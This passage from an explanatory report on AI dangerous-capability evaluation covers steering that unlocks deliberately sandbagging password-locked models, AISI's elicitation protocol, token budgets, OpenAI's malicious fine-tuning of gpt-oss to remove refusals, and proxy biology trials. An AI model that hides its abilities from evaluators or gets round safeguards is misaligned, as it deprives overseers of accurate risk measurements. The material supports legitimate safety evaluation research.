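It would help to have a method that is as reliable as fine-tuning but leaves the model unchanged. Le and colleagues claim to have one, and it is a form of the steering that failed in *The Elicitation Game*. They compare the model's internal activity when it answers honestly with its activity when it underperforms, and find the direction $v$ in which the two differ. While the model runs, they change its activity $h$ to

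$$h - (h^{\top}v)\,v + t^{*}v.$$

The middle term removes the activity's current value along $v$, and the last term replaces it with $t^{*}$, its value when the model is honest. Earlier steering attempts only pushed the activity some way in the right direction. Le and colleagues found that the lock has a threshold. In one model, accuracy stayed low until the value was about 60% of the way to the honest one, then rose sharply, so a push that stopped halfway would have looked like a total failure.

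This method recovered 99% and 94% of the missing ability on two of the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but only 44% on a third. A direction that Le's team found using school science questions also unlocked hidden knowledge about dangerous subjects. This could be very useful because an evaluator wouldn't need a dangerous demonstration.

The method needs at least a few honest answers from the model, which the researchers got from the password-locked models by using the password. Two to five pairs of examples were enough, but an evaluator testing a model that is really sandbagging may not have even those. The method also failed on circuit-broken models, which scramble their internal activity again at every step. On code, it worked for models that specialise in programming but was fragile on a general one. For now, it is a good extra test but doesn't replace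 fine-tuning.

### The UK institute's protocol

These experiments use such varied methods that it is hard to apply lessons from one to another. AISI had the same problem internally, and in July 2025 it published a checklist-style protocol for elicitation experiments. Before starting, researchers set a baseline, decide what kind of analysis they will do, and run a small pilot. They record what didn't work as well as what did, so that colleagues don't repeat it. They also look for glaring failures and fix them, make sure the model has suitable tools, and review prompting techniques that might help. AISI admits that parts of this are still a craft, and a working group keeps revising them.

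The protocol also links effort to a particular kind of attacker. Attackers differ in how well they know elicitation techniques, whether they know the subject well enough to judge the model's answers, and how much computing power they can afford. A model can therefore have a separate result for each kind of attacker. AISI thinks these experiments might also help with forecasting, because later models may do unaided what a model can do today with a lot of help.

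Some of the checklist's ideas have spread to other countries. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), to which the UK and the US belong, refers evaluators to AISI's work in its guidance on automatically graded tests. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends splitting the test questions into three sets. Evaluators explore two to five questions by hand, use 70% to 80% of the total to tune prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. Holding questions back matters because if someone tries fifty prompts on the same questions and reports the best result, that score is partly luck. NAAIMES also wants evaluators to state how much reasoning effort they allowed and whether safeguards were on.

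METR deliberately breaks the spirit of this rule by correcting faults in the final test. It wants to estimate what a later team could achieve, so it accepts some risk of setting the score too high. That risk is reasonable when making a safety decision, but not when ranking two models.

Sorting failures also takes a lot of reading. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 test transcripts, and AISI says many of its transcripts run to dozens of pages. The transcripts contained refusals and faulty tool use, the kinds of failure METR would correct.

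### Whether scores level off

In METR's 2024 study, the agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. At that time, an evaluator could set a generous limit and be fairly sure that more tokens wouldn't change the result. AISI's later cyber tests allowed a hundred times as many tokens, and scores were still going up.

McFadyen and colleagues checked for a plateau by looking at the last doubling of the budget before the limit. If $y(B)$ is the score at budget $B$, the rate of improvement at the limit is

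$$g = \frac{y(\text{limit}) - y(\text{limit}/2)}{\log_{10} 2},$$

in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They count a model as having levelled off if $g$ is below 1, which means that the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

On 71 short cyber tasks, none of the ten models had levelled off at 50 million tokens. On the practice network that takes a human expert about 20 hours, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two were Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, and Mythos Preview, the newest. The researchers think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. A plateau can therefore mean that a model is weak or that the test is too easy for it.

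Raising the token limit makes less difference for ordinary software work. On one set of programming tasks, going from 16 million tokens, already a common maximum, to 30 million added only 0.3 points. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the limit rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens, a range that the more generous public tests already cover. Splitting the tokens among many short attempts helped most on plain questions and least on tasks where the model works in a computer environment that keeps its state, so extra attempts are a poor substitute for long runs on those tasks.

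Even a real plateau on short tasks wouldn't show what a model can do on long ones. AISI finds that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A limit of 50 million tokens will therefore cut off most attempts at an attack that would take a skilled person a week, however able the model is.

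Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget than older ones. AISI estimates that, for models released over the past year, the trend in cyber ability is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that keeps the same small budget will miss more of each new model's ability, so a safety margin wide enough for the last model may be too narrow for the next.

*Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026) compares the effects of giving agents more computation and more information. Extra computation had an effect of 0.13 for the smallest model. For GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.5, the effect was about 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero, while information still helped. This may still be compatible with AISI's results, because an agent in a practice network can use extra tokens to get information by running a command and seeing what happens.

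To decide when to stop, AISI and Irregular suggest that evaluators look at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high when the budget is too small for any attempt to work, falls as successes appear, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget that minimizes this cost is sensible for an attacker who cares about money, but a state might be willing to pay ten times as much. AISI is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which would require checking that a larger budget no longer lets the model do harder tasks, and on predicting the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. Such predictions would save money and reduce harm from testing, since a long run gives an agent more chances to misbehave, a concern in OpenAI's cyber tests of July 2026.

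In the meantime, evaluators can at least report the whole curve of scores against spending. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) writes that a single score is fine if spending more barely changes it, and that otherwise the measure has to take spending into account.

### Whether to publish the methods

Some critics think that groups like METR shouldn't do this work in public. In an online debate about how much untapped ability current models have, one critic argued that evaluators who are bad at elicitation miss dangerous abilities and make people feel safer than they should, while evaluators who are good at it are publicly competing to make models more capable. The critic also argued that companies move on to the next model long before anyone has learned to use the current one fully, and that tricks that work on weak models are likely to work on stronger ones.

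Defenders replied that evaluators add very little to what companies already do. They pointed to METR's own study, where OpenAI's training achieved far more than METR's scaffolding, and argued that anyone who wants a better agent is better off waiting six months for a better model. Since then, companies have trained their models heavily with reinforcement learning, which probably brings out most of the abilities that are easy to reach. The critic didn't accept METR as a fair test, because METR isn't in the business of building coding agents, and companies in that business put a lot of work into scaffolding. Another participant, who doubted that a good scaffold adds much, conceded that reasoning models had shown there was a lot left to gain from training.

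The two sides disagree about the size of the elicitation gap, which matters for both testing and publishing. The more people can add to a well-trained model's performance, the more light tests miss and the more published methods help attackers. A large gap therefore makes thorough testing essential and publishing the methods risky. It would be inconsistent to claim, about the same model and task, that light tests are badly misleading and that publishing a method for better ones is harmless.

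The gap probably varies by task, though. Companies make money from coding agents and have a strong incentive to find the best scaffolds for them, so an evaluator who publishes a slightly better one changes little. No company profits from a model's ability to help with biological weapons, so evaluators may be the only people looking for ways to increase it. One person who doubted that the gap is growing thought it quite plausible that a decent effort could make models much more helpful for such weapons. Keeping such a method private could delay attackers by a long time.

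By this reasoning, most of the work described here was safe to publish. An attacker could learn from AISI's token curves to let the model run for longer, but most attackers would try that anyway. METR's guidelines and AISI's checklist are general good practice. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a scaffold or a set of training examples aimed at one dangerous skill. The critic's side also allowed for a middle course, in which researchers show policymakers that an old model can do something alarming but keep the prompt to themselves. Outsiders then can't check the claim, so a second team would need private access to the method. With that access, the second team could also try to beat the first team's score, as METR suggests.

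## OpenAI's attempt to make its open model as dangerous as possible

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of language models that anyone can download, run and retrain. Before the release, its researchers took the larger of the two and deliberately trained it to refuse nothing and to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks. They called this malicious fine-tuning, and described it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. (An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights.)

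### Why published weights call for the most effort

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can respond to bad test results by changing the model. In autumn 2026 OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, early access to a closed model, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the separate filters switched off rarely refused requests on one misuse test. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request.

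That repair would do little for an open-weight model, because users can undo it. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the research institute's work on AI and biotechnology, says her team found removing the safeguards from such models "pretty trivial and low-cost". The developer also can't see who is using the model, close a user's account or take the model back.

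How much effort a test needs depends on how the developer plans to release the model. A test needs the least effort when outsiders can only send prompts to a server. If the company also lets customers fine-tune the model, evaluators need to find out what someone could train it to do despite the company's checks. Once the weights are public, those checks no longer apply, and attackers can work on the model for as long as they like.

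Before gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. OpenAI's researchers objected that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker would change.

### The attacker OpenAI imagined

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. It also assumed this attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That seems reasonable, since an attacker who could do that would have little need for gpt-oss. OpenAI then took the attacker's role, using its most effective internal training methods.

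The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, without damaging its general ability. They also had one version practise biology tasks and another practise cyber tasks, each with suitable tools. They left out AI self-improvement, the third kind of risk OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far below the threshold and further training seemed unlikely to change that.

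OpenAI needed to know whether the retrained gpt-oss reached the "High" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI couldn't test that directly, so it compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below High. If the retrained gpt-oss is weaker than o3, it is probably below High too. OpenAI also tested three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download.

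### The biology and cyber results

The table combines the study's main biology tests with expert scores from the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety report OpenAI published with the models.

| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% (a strong individual), 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
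| ProtocolQA: finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median), 54% (a stricter standard) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (a strong individual) | Below |

The released model scored zero on the long written answers because it refused to give them. Much of the gain on them came from removing refusals, so it is a poor measure of how much biology the model learned from the extra training. The model had a real weakness in finding mistakes in procedures, which persisted even after the researchers added training aimed at it.

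The retrained model beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice questions and did worse than o3 on the other three tests. On a separate set of tests run with SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was generally the most capable open-weight model, but the comparison favoured it because OpenAI hadn't retrained the others or given them the same tools. On most tests, another open model scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss without browsing.

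OpenAI had also tried to limit the model's knowledge of biology by filtering its original training material and roughly halving several biology datasets. This seems to have had little effect, because o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose biology data hadn't been cut this way, performed about as well on the biology tests. The researchers suggest that attackers may therefore gain little by putting the missing material back, but they hadn't tried it, and they list it among the things that might still make the model more capable.

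The retraining had much less effect in the cyber tests. The researchers trained the model on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles that involve breaking into a small system to find hidden text. On professional-level puzzles it hadn't seen, the model did slightly better than before, but the gain was within the margin of error. It scored 3 percentage points below o3, according to the model card. On five practice networks, every model scored 0% without help.

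There are a few likely reasons. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. Browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. The model mostly failed because it managed its time badly, gave up on promising approaches or guessed, and these problems aren't specific to hacking. OpenAI had already trained it heavily as an agent, so the easy improvements had probably been made.

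Other methods, such as training on successful examples or having the model choose between several possible actions, added at most 4 points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer might manage that many, but it would probably deter an attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed on a live network. OpenAI mostly used the extra computing for more attempts and more options at each step. AISI's later results suggest that much longer runs might have found more, though an agent that gives up early wouldn't benefit much from them.

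### The case for release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level in biology or cyber. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss, though the study wasn't meant to settle the overall level of risk.

One of the two arguments here is that gpt-oss is below the threshold for High capability. This depends on o3 being a good reference point, and o3 was close to the threshold in biology, so there wasn't much room for error. OpenAI was already treating a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in that field.

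The other argument for releasing gpt-oss is that it adds little to what people can already download. OpenAI granted that it might add a small amount of biological capability but thought it didn't significantly advance the frontier. This argument is weaker than it looks because small increases add up. If each new open model scored 2 points more than the best one before it (an invented number), the best open model would be 20 points better after ten releases, even though every developer could truthfully say that its own release made little difference. OpenAI's researchers recognised this and warned that developers also need to consider absolute risk.

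OpenAI also listed reasons it might have missed something. Its training sets were fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Its scaffolds were simple. Most of the biology tests were harmless proxies, and some results were too noisy to show which of two models was better.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, an outside expert, to review its method. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it wanted a review rather than a second test because few organisations outside the major AI labs have the infrastructure and expertise for such training.

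This made the review cheaper but also much less independent. METR (2025) worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. Recommendations had to be achievable within 14 business days. OpenAI first gave the reviewers an early draft, details of the training data, and transcripts from a version of o4-mini that it had maliciously fine-tuned in an earlier trial of the method. It did not ask METR whether releasing gpt-oss was a good idea.

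The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked highly urgent. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA, which had overstated how well models did, and tested every model again. ProtocolQA mattered a great deal because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. OpenAI also added training on finding errors in procedures, introduced a new test whose answers weren't online, and separated refusals from lack of ability in its results.

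OpenAI declined to use more elaborate scaffolding on every test because it expected little gain. It also rejected a proposal to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria, saying this would leave a gap. Another proposal was to measure how well open models could fill in where closed models refuse. This is worth measuring, since an attacker could use a stronger closed model for most of the work and gpt-oss only for the rest. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its harmless proxy questions, so the comparison would show little about real malicious tasks.

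METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI counts 9 of these as adopted, while METR's table adds up to 8. The difference may come from METR's request for clear criteria for High, which METR classed as only partly addressed. OpenAI first answered that it makes a holistic judgement, then said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't disclose them. So outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from the thresholds.

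### When a test team can stand in for attackers

The study's conclusions depend on whether it met Barnett and Thiergart's standard for misuse, which is that evaluators must be better than attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the term "bounding adversary" for a test team at least as dangerous as the people it stands in for. Judging such a test mostly means comparing the two groups' labour and skill. For example, a hundred full-time contractors would probably outnumber the lone terrorists likely to misuse a model and be more skilled individually.

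OpenAI did fairly well by this standard for August 2025. Few attackers could match its training methods, and those with far more money or skill might be able to build their own model.

But this reasoning only holds while training methods and scaffolds stay the same. Both improve, partly through the work of thousands of researchers with no bad intentions. Redwood Research thinks a developer probably can't find a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community". The developer of a closed model doesn't need one, because it can rerun the test as methods improve, its test team can read the same published research as the attackers, and it can add safeguards if the result gets worse.

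A developer that has published the weights can rerun the test too, but if the result is bad, it can only warn people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the threshold is 50, the test team reaches 42, and outside progress adds 3 points a year. The model will cross the threshold during the third year. The developer of a closed model would have more than two years to prepare, but the developer of an open one has to predict the crossing before release, which means forecasting several years of other people's research.

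The attacker doesn't have to do this research either. METR points out that a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss heavily for its own purposes and publish the result, which someone with few resources could then build on. OpenAI left this possibility out of its threat model, so METR did not assess it.

The best reply is probably that gpt-oss will be obsolete by then, because attackers will use stronger open models if they are available. This may well be right about gpt-oss, since by 2026 RAND's team had found open-weight models with abilities quite comparable to those of frontier models. But the reply holds only because other developers released stronger models, and those developers faced the same problem in their own tests.

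### The dangerous model left in the laboratory

OpenAI did not release the retrained versions of gpt-oss. It described the method only in general terms, and judged that the benefit of openness outweighed the help the description might give an attacker.

A thief would have gained little from the removal of refusals, since anyone could do the same to the public model. The biology training would have helped a thief more, because OpenAI notes that assembling some of the data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. The retrained cyber model was barely better than the public one, so a thief would have gained almost nothing by stealing it.

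But OpenAI could only learn this by doing the training. If the retraining had worked much better, the company would have had a model that exceeded its own threshold. Testing this way reduces the risk of releasing a dangerous model to the public, but it makes safety depend on the laboratory's security, which has to be better the more successful the training is. The developer has to limit who can access the weights, keep few copies, and preferably delete them after the tests.

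Making a dangerous version is still worthwhile if the developer would otherwise publish the model untested, since anyone could then attempt the same training. It is less worthwhile if several organisations each make their own version to check the first result. This is a reason to review the method instead, as METR did, though the reasons OpenAI gave were cost and expertise.

### Who ran such tests in 2026

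Thinking Machines, an AI company that specialises in models its customers can adapt, released the weights of its Inkling model in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported at the time that the company would release the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, only after testing. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) says the company used a fine-tuning study to look for worst-case abilities, ran internal tests and gave four outside organisations early access. One of these, FAR.AI, tried to elicit dangerous abilities in cyber and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects.

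Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. This, too, is mainly a claim about added risk, but the company accepted that such a finding isn't enough and also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. For future models, it suggests releasing in stages, such as by first offering monitored access or fine-tuning on its own servers. This could partly answer Redwood Research's objection, because the developer would see what outsiders can do with the model while still being able to withdraw it.

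*K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of six open models released in November, takes the older approach. Its safety chapter covers 88 sets of safety questions, with 16,458 scored answers per model, and 311 tasks for agents. These tests measure how the models behave as released, so even a perfect score wouldn't show what the largest model could do after a few weeks of hostile training.

Meta's approach is less clear. In August, it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a home computer. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta assessed the model under its own framework for open-weight models, but that doesn't establish whether Meta retrained it to look for the worst case. Meta also promised to publish the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining risk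 of the original Muse Spark acceptable for use within Meta AI, the company's own product, but that conclusion doesn't automatically apply to a version that anyone can download.

No developer has to do any of this just because a rival did. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point criticizes developers for measuring safety privately against their own standards, and calls for them to be tested before an open release on how well their models resist the removal of safeguards. Many companies would resist rules that went as far as a ban. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 of them, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

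Outside groups can easily test whether a model's safeguards can be removed, but RAND's experience suggests that the removal will usually succeed. Measuring how much specialist training could add to a model's dangerous capabilities is far more expensive, and according to OpenAI, few organisations other than the major developers could do it.

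## Biology and chemistry tests that use harmless substitutes

*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors, describes how a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, used its drug-discovery program to look for poisonous molecules. The researchers normally steer the program away from such molecules, but a Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference about how such programs could be misused. In less than six hours the program produced 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' target. Some were known chemical weapons, and many of the new ones were predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

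The work needed only a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Urbina and Ekins stopped because they wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. They didn't use the computer to narrow down the list or test any of the substances, and nobody made any of them, as King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) confirms. The paper leaves out details of the approach, although its reviewers could see them. Ekins later said in a set of slides that the team had censored itself and that the editor and reviewers then cut more. The team also wrote that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

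Outside experts disagreed about how much this proved. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe told Scientific American that once the researchers could show a potential threat, they had an obligation to go no further. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, said that what seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice in past programmes, and she thought new rules could be premature without better evidence. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer-drug research, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the program, but not that the molecules were toxic.

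The company would have had to make the poisons to satisfy Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. Evaluators of AI models have the same problem when they test for chemical or biological weapons capabilities, because a successful test would produce either a dangerous agent or a usable recipe for one. In cyber tests, AISI can watch a complete attack on a practice network and then delete the network, but a recipe that works in a test also works outside it. Evaluators in biology and chemistry therefore have to use proxy tasks, whose results are useful only if they indicate something about the real task.

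### What each substitute leaves out

Written questions are the cheapest proxy. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a new set of 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. The company Scale AI developed it with the US government's centre for AI standards. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally got half the questions right, and the best scored about 67%. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them.

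Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. By June 2025 the best models were clearly beating experts on most public sets and approaching full marks. Ho and Berg think a poor score on a question set is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a good score is highly ambiguous because the questions leave out so much of the real task.

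A poor score is only reassuring if the evaluators tried hard enough to get a good one. The blog Planned Obsolescence mentions a test in which AI models were much worse than researchers with doctorates at finding faults in laboratory procedures. The researchers could use tools and the models couldn't, so a model with web search might have done a lot better.

Some question sets come closer to laboratory work. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Ho and Berg consider the test much more informative than sets that resemble a science quiz. They are less impressed by ProtocolQA because its writers added errors to published procedures, and an attacker could look up the correct version. Their criticism also applies to OpenAI's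 assessment of gpt-oss, which relied heavily on ProtocolQA.

A written test of the model alone also leaves out the person using it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with AI help scored 28% on the virology test, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. Even if the novices had somewhat weaker models, they probably failed to get many of the correct answers those models could have given. They may still have done much better than they would have without AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

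None of this tests whether someone can do the work by hand. Biologists talk about "tacit knowledge", know-how that people gain through practice and can't easily put into words. An attacker also needs a laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up without anyone noticing. Ho and Berg found that companies' tests hardly covered either obstacle, but they doubted that physical skill matters as much as some sceptics believe. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their colleagues at SecureBio go further, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection.

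Evaluators can safely test how much a model helps with hands-on laboratory work if they choose a harmless procedure. OpenAI picked a standard reaction for joining pieces of DNA, partly because it has controlled ingredients and a clear measure of success. These features make the result easy to interpret, but they also make the task simpler than work with living cells.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test proxies. Researchers would describe many tasks along the same set of dimensions, calculate how similar the tasks are, and test whether performance on one predicts performance on others like it. The paper suggests requiring an $R^2$ above 0.25, which means the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in performance on the other tasks. This is a fairly low bar, and the method can't check the final step, from the most realistic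 safe task to the dangerous one, because nobody can collect results for the dangerous task.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 to work through five tasks.

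The tasks were harmless substitutes for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small amounts of liquid accurately, keep cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

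The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks (cell, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at keeping cells alive (69% against 55%), though this difference just missed statistical significance. It also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

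So few people finished that the main comparison is very weak. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. With so few finishing, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

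To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated the ratio

$$U = \frac{\text{success rate with AI}}{\text{success rate without AI}}$$

for a typical task of this kind. A value of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Their estimate was 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the model gives a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range.

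The range is wide enough that AI might have slightly hurt participants' performance, made no difference, or more than doubled their success rate. Suppose that 20 in 100 novices would succeed at a typical task with only the internet. With AI, about 15 would succeed if the true ratio is 0.74, about 28 if it is 1.42, and about 52 if it is 2.62. Values near the middle of the range are more likely than those at the ends, and under the model, the chance of at least some benefit is 85.5%. The trial doesn't show that AI fails to help, but it doesn't establish a 1.4-fold improvement either.

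Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers in this field to stop reporting "no significant difference" as if it were evidence of safety. They recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide in advance how large an effect would be worrying, such as a ratio of 5, and then check whether the data rule it out. Active Site's trial gives good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't have an effect that large on a typical task, but it doesn't rule out that they doubled success.

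A ratio also doesn't show how likely success is. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is fivefold, and so is a rise from 10% to 50%. If people can do the task only with AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a warning that needs the closest scrutiny. Estimating the risk of attack from a ratio takes further guesswork. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold result in a repeat of the trial with only a twofold rise in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

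### Whether the trial pushed hard enough

This was a moderate effort by the standards of the earlier elicitation experiments. The safety classifiers were off, participants could switch between the leading models, and everyone had four hours of training in using AI. But the researchers didn't fine-tune a model for the tasks or build special scaffolding, and four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to the model. Hong and colleagues accept that more skilled users might have achieved more, and warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They also found that participants who used AI more did no better at keeping cells alive, so telling people to use it more might not have helped.

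In other ways the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. It supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and it split the work into separate tasks, so no participant had to carry out a whole project. Before the trial began, Ho and Berg had predicted that a supplied laboratory could make AI look too useful. They also predicted that a short study could make AI look less useful than it would be to a determined attacker with more time, and nobody knows which error is larger.

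The models themselves seem to have been a large part of the problem, along with the novices' lack of practical skill. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND went through the trial's transcripts for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

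This makes the trial much less reassuring about later models, because developers can correct bad advice even if novices' laboratory skills don't improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. That doesn't establish that a novice would succeed with it, and as of November 2026 nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

The delay is hard to avoid. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote for METR (2026) that four frontier models came out while it was running. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial cost $1.9 million, which he considers comparable to the cost of a leading question set, but it took four people more than a year. He proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests used in between can be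 trusted.

His plan suits only closed models, whose developers can still add safeguards after a bad result. He thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable for these models if misuse is unlikely.

Some studies with people start before the model is released. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares how non-experts in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects do with a then-unreleased frontier model and with ordinary internet access. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable red teams, which play the part of attackers. Recruiting and vetting on that scale before every release would be a heavy burden.

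Righetti also points out that Active Site tested only one kind of attacker. A trial of whether AI helps a team of experts design something new would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define and the research needs closer oversight. He thinks researchers should start testing designs for such trials now.

### The case for a more realistic trial

Planned Obsolescence proposed a "gold standard" trial well before Active Site ran its own. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, access to a secure laboratory resembling a garage lab, and perhaps three months. They would have to find a procedure, buy equipment, deal with suppliers' customer checks and teach themselves the practical skills. Anyone who succeeded would win a large prize.

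With 153 participants, the $50,000 grants alone would come to $7.65 million, four times the whole cost of Active Site's trial. The argument for spending this much is that the decisions at stake are also very expensive. A company might have to pause development, keep its weights private or adopt much stricter security, and it is unlikely to do any of these just because a model passed a written test. Each time models pass one test, sceptics can reasonably ask for a harder one. If abilities improve quickly, a model could become dangerous before anyone has a test that would convince the people making these decisions.

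Under the proposal, people would also agree beforehand on what result would justify action. This may be its most useful part, since it would help even if nobody ran the full trial. The blog leaves open whether the threshold should be 5% of participants succeeding or 50%.

For safety, the proposed trial would use a defective virus that could cause mild, treatable symptoms at worst, with an expert watching and ready to step in. A trusted team working with law enforcement could take over especially dangerous steps, such as thinking up harmful designs. These precautions are sensible, but each makes part of the trial a proxy again. If the trusted team does the hardest steps, the trial can't show whether a novice with AI could have done them.

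### What a result could teach an attacker

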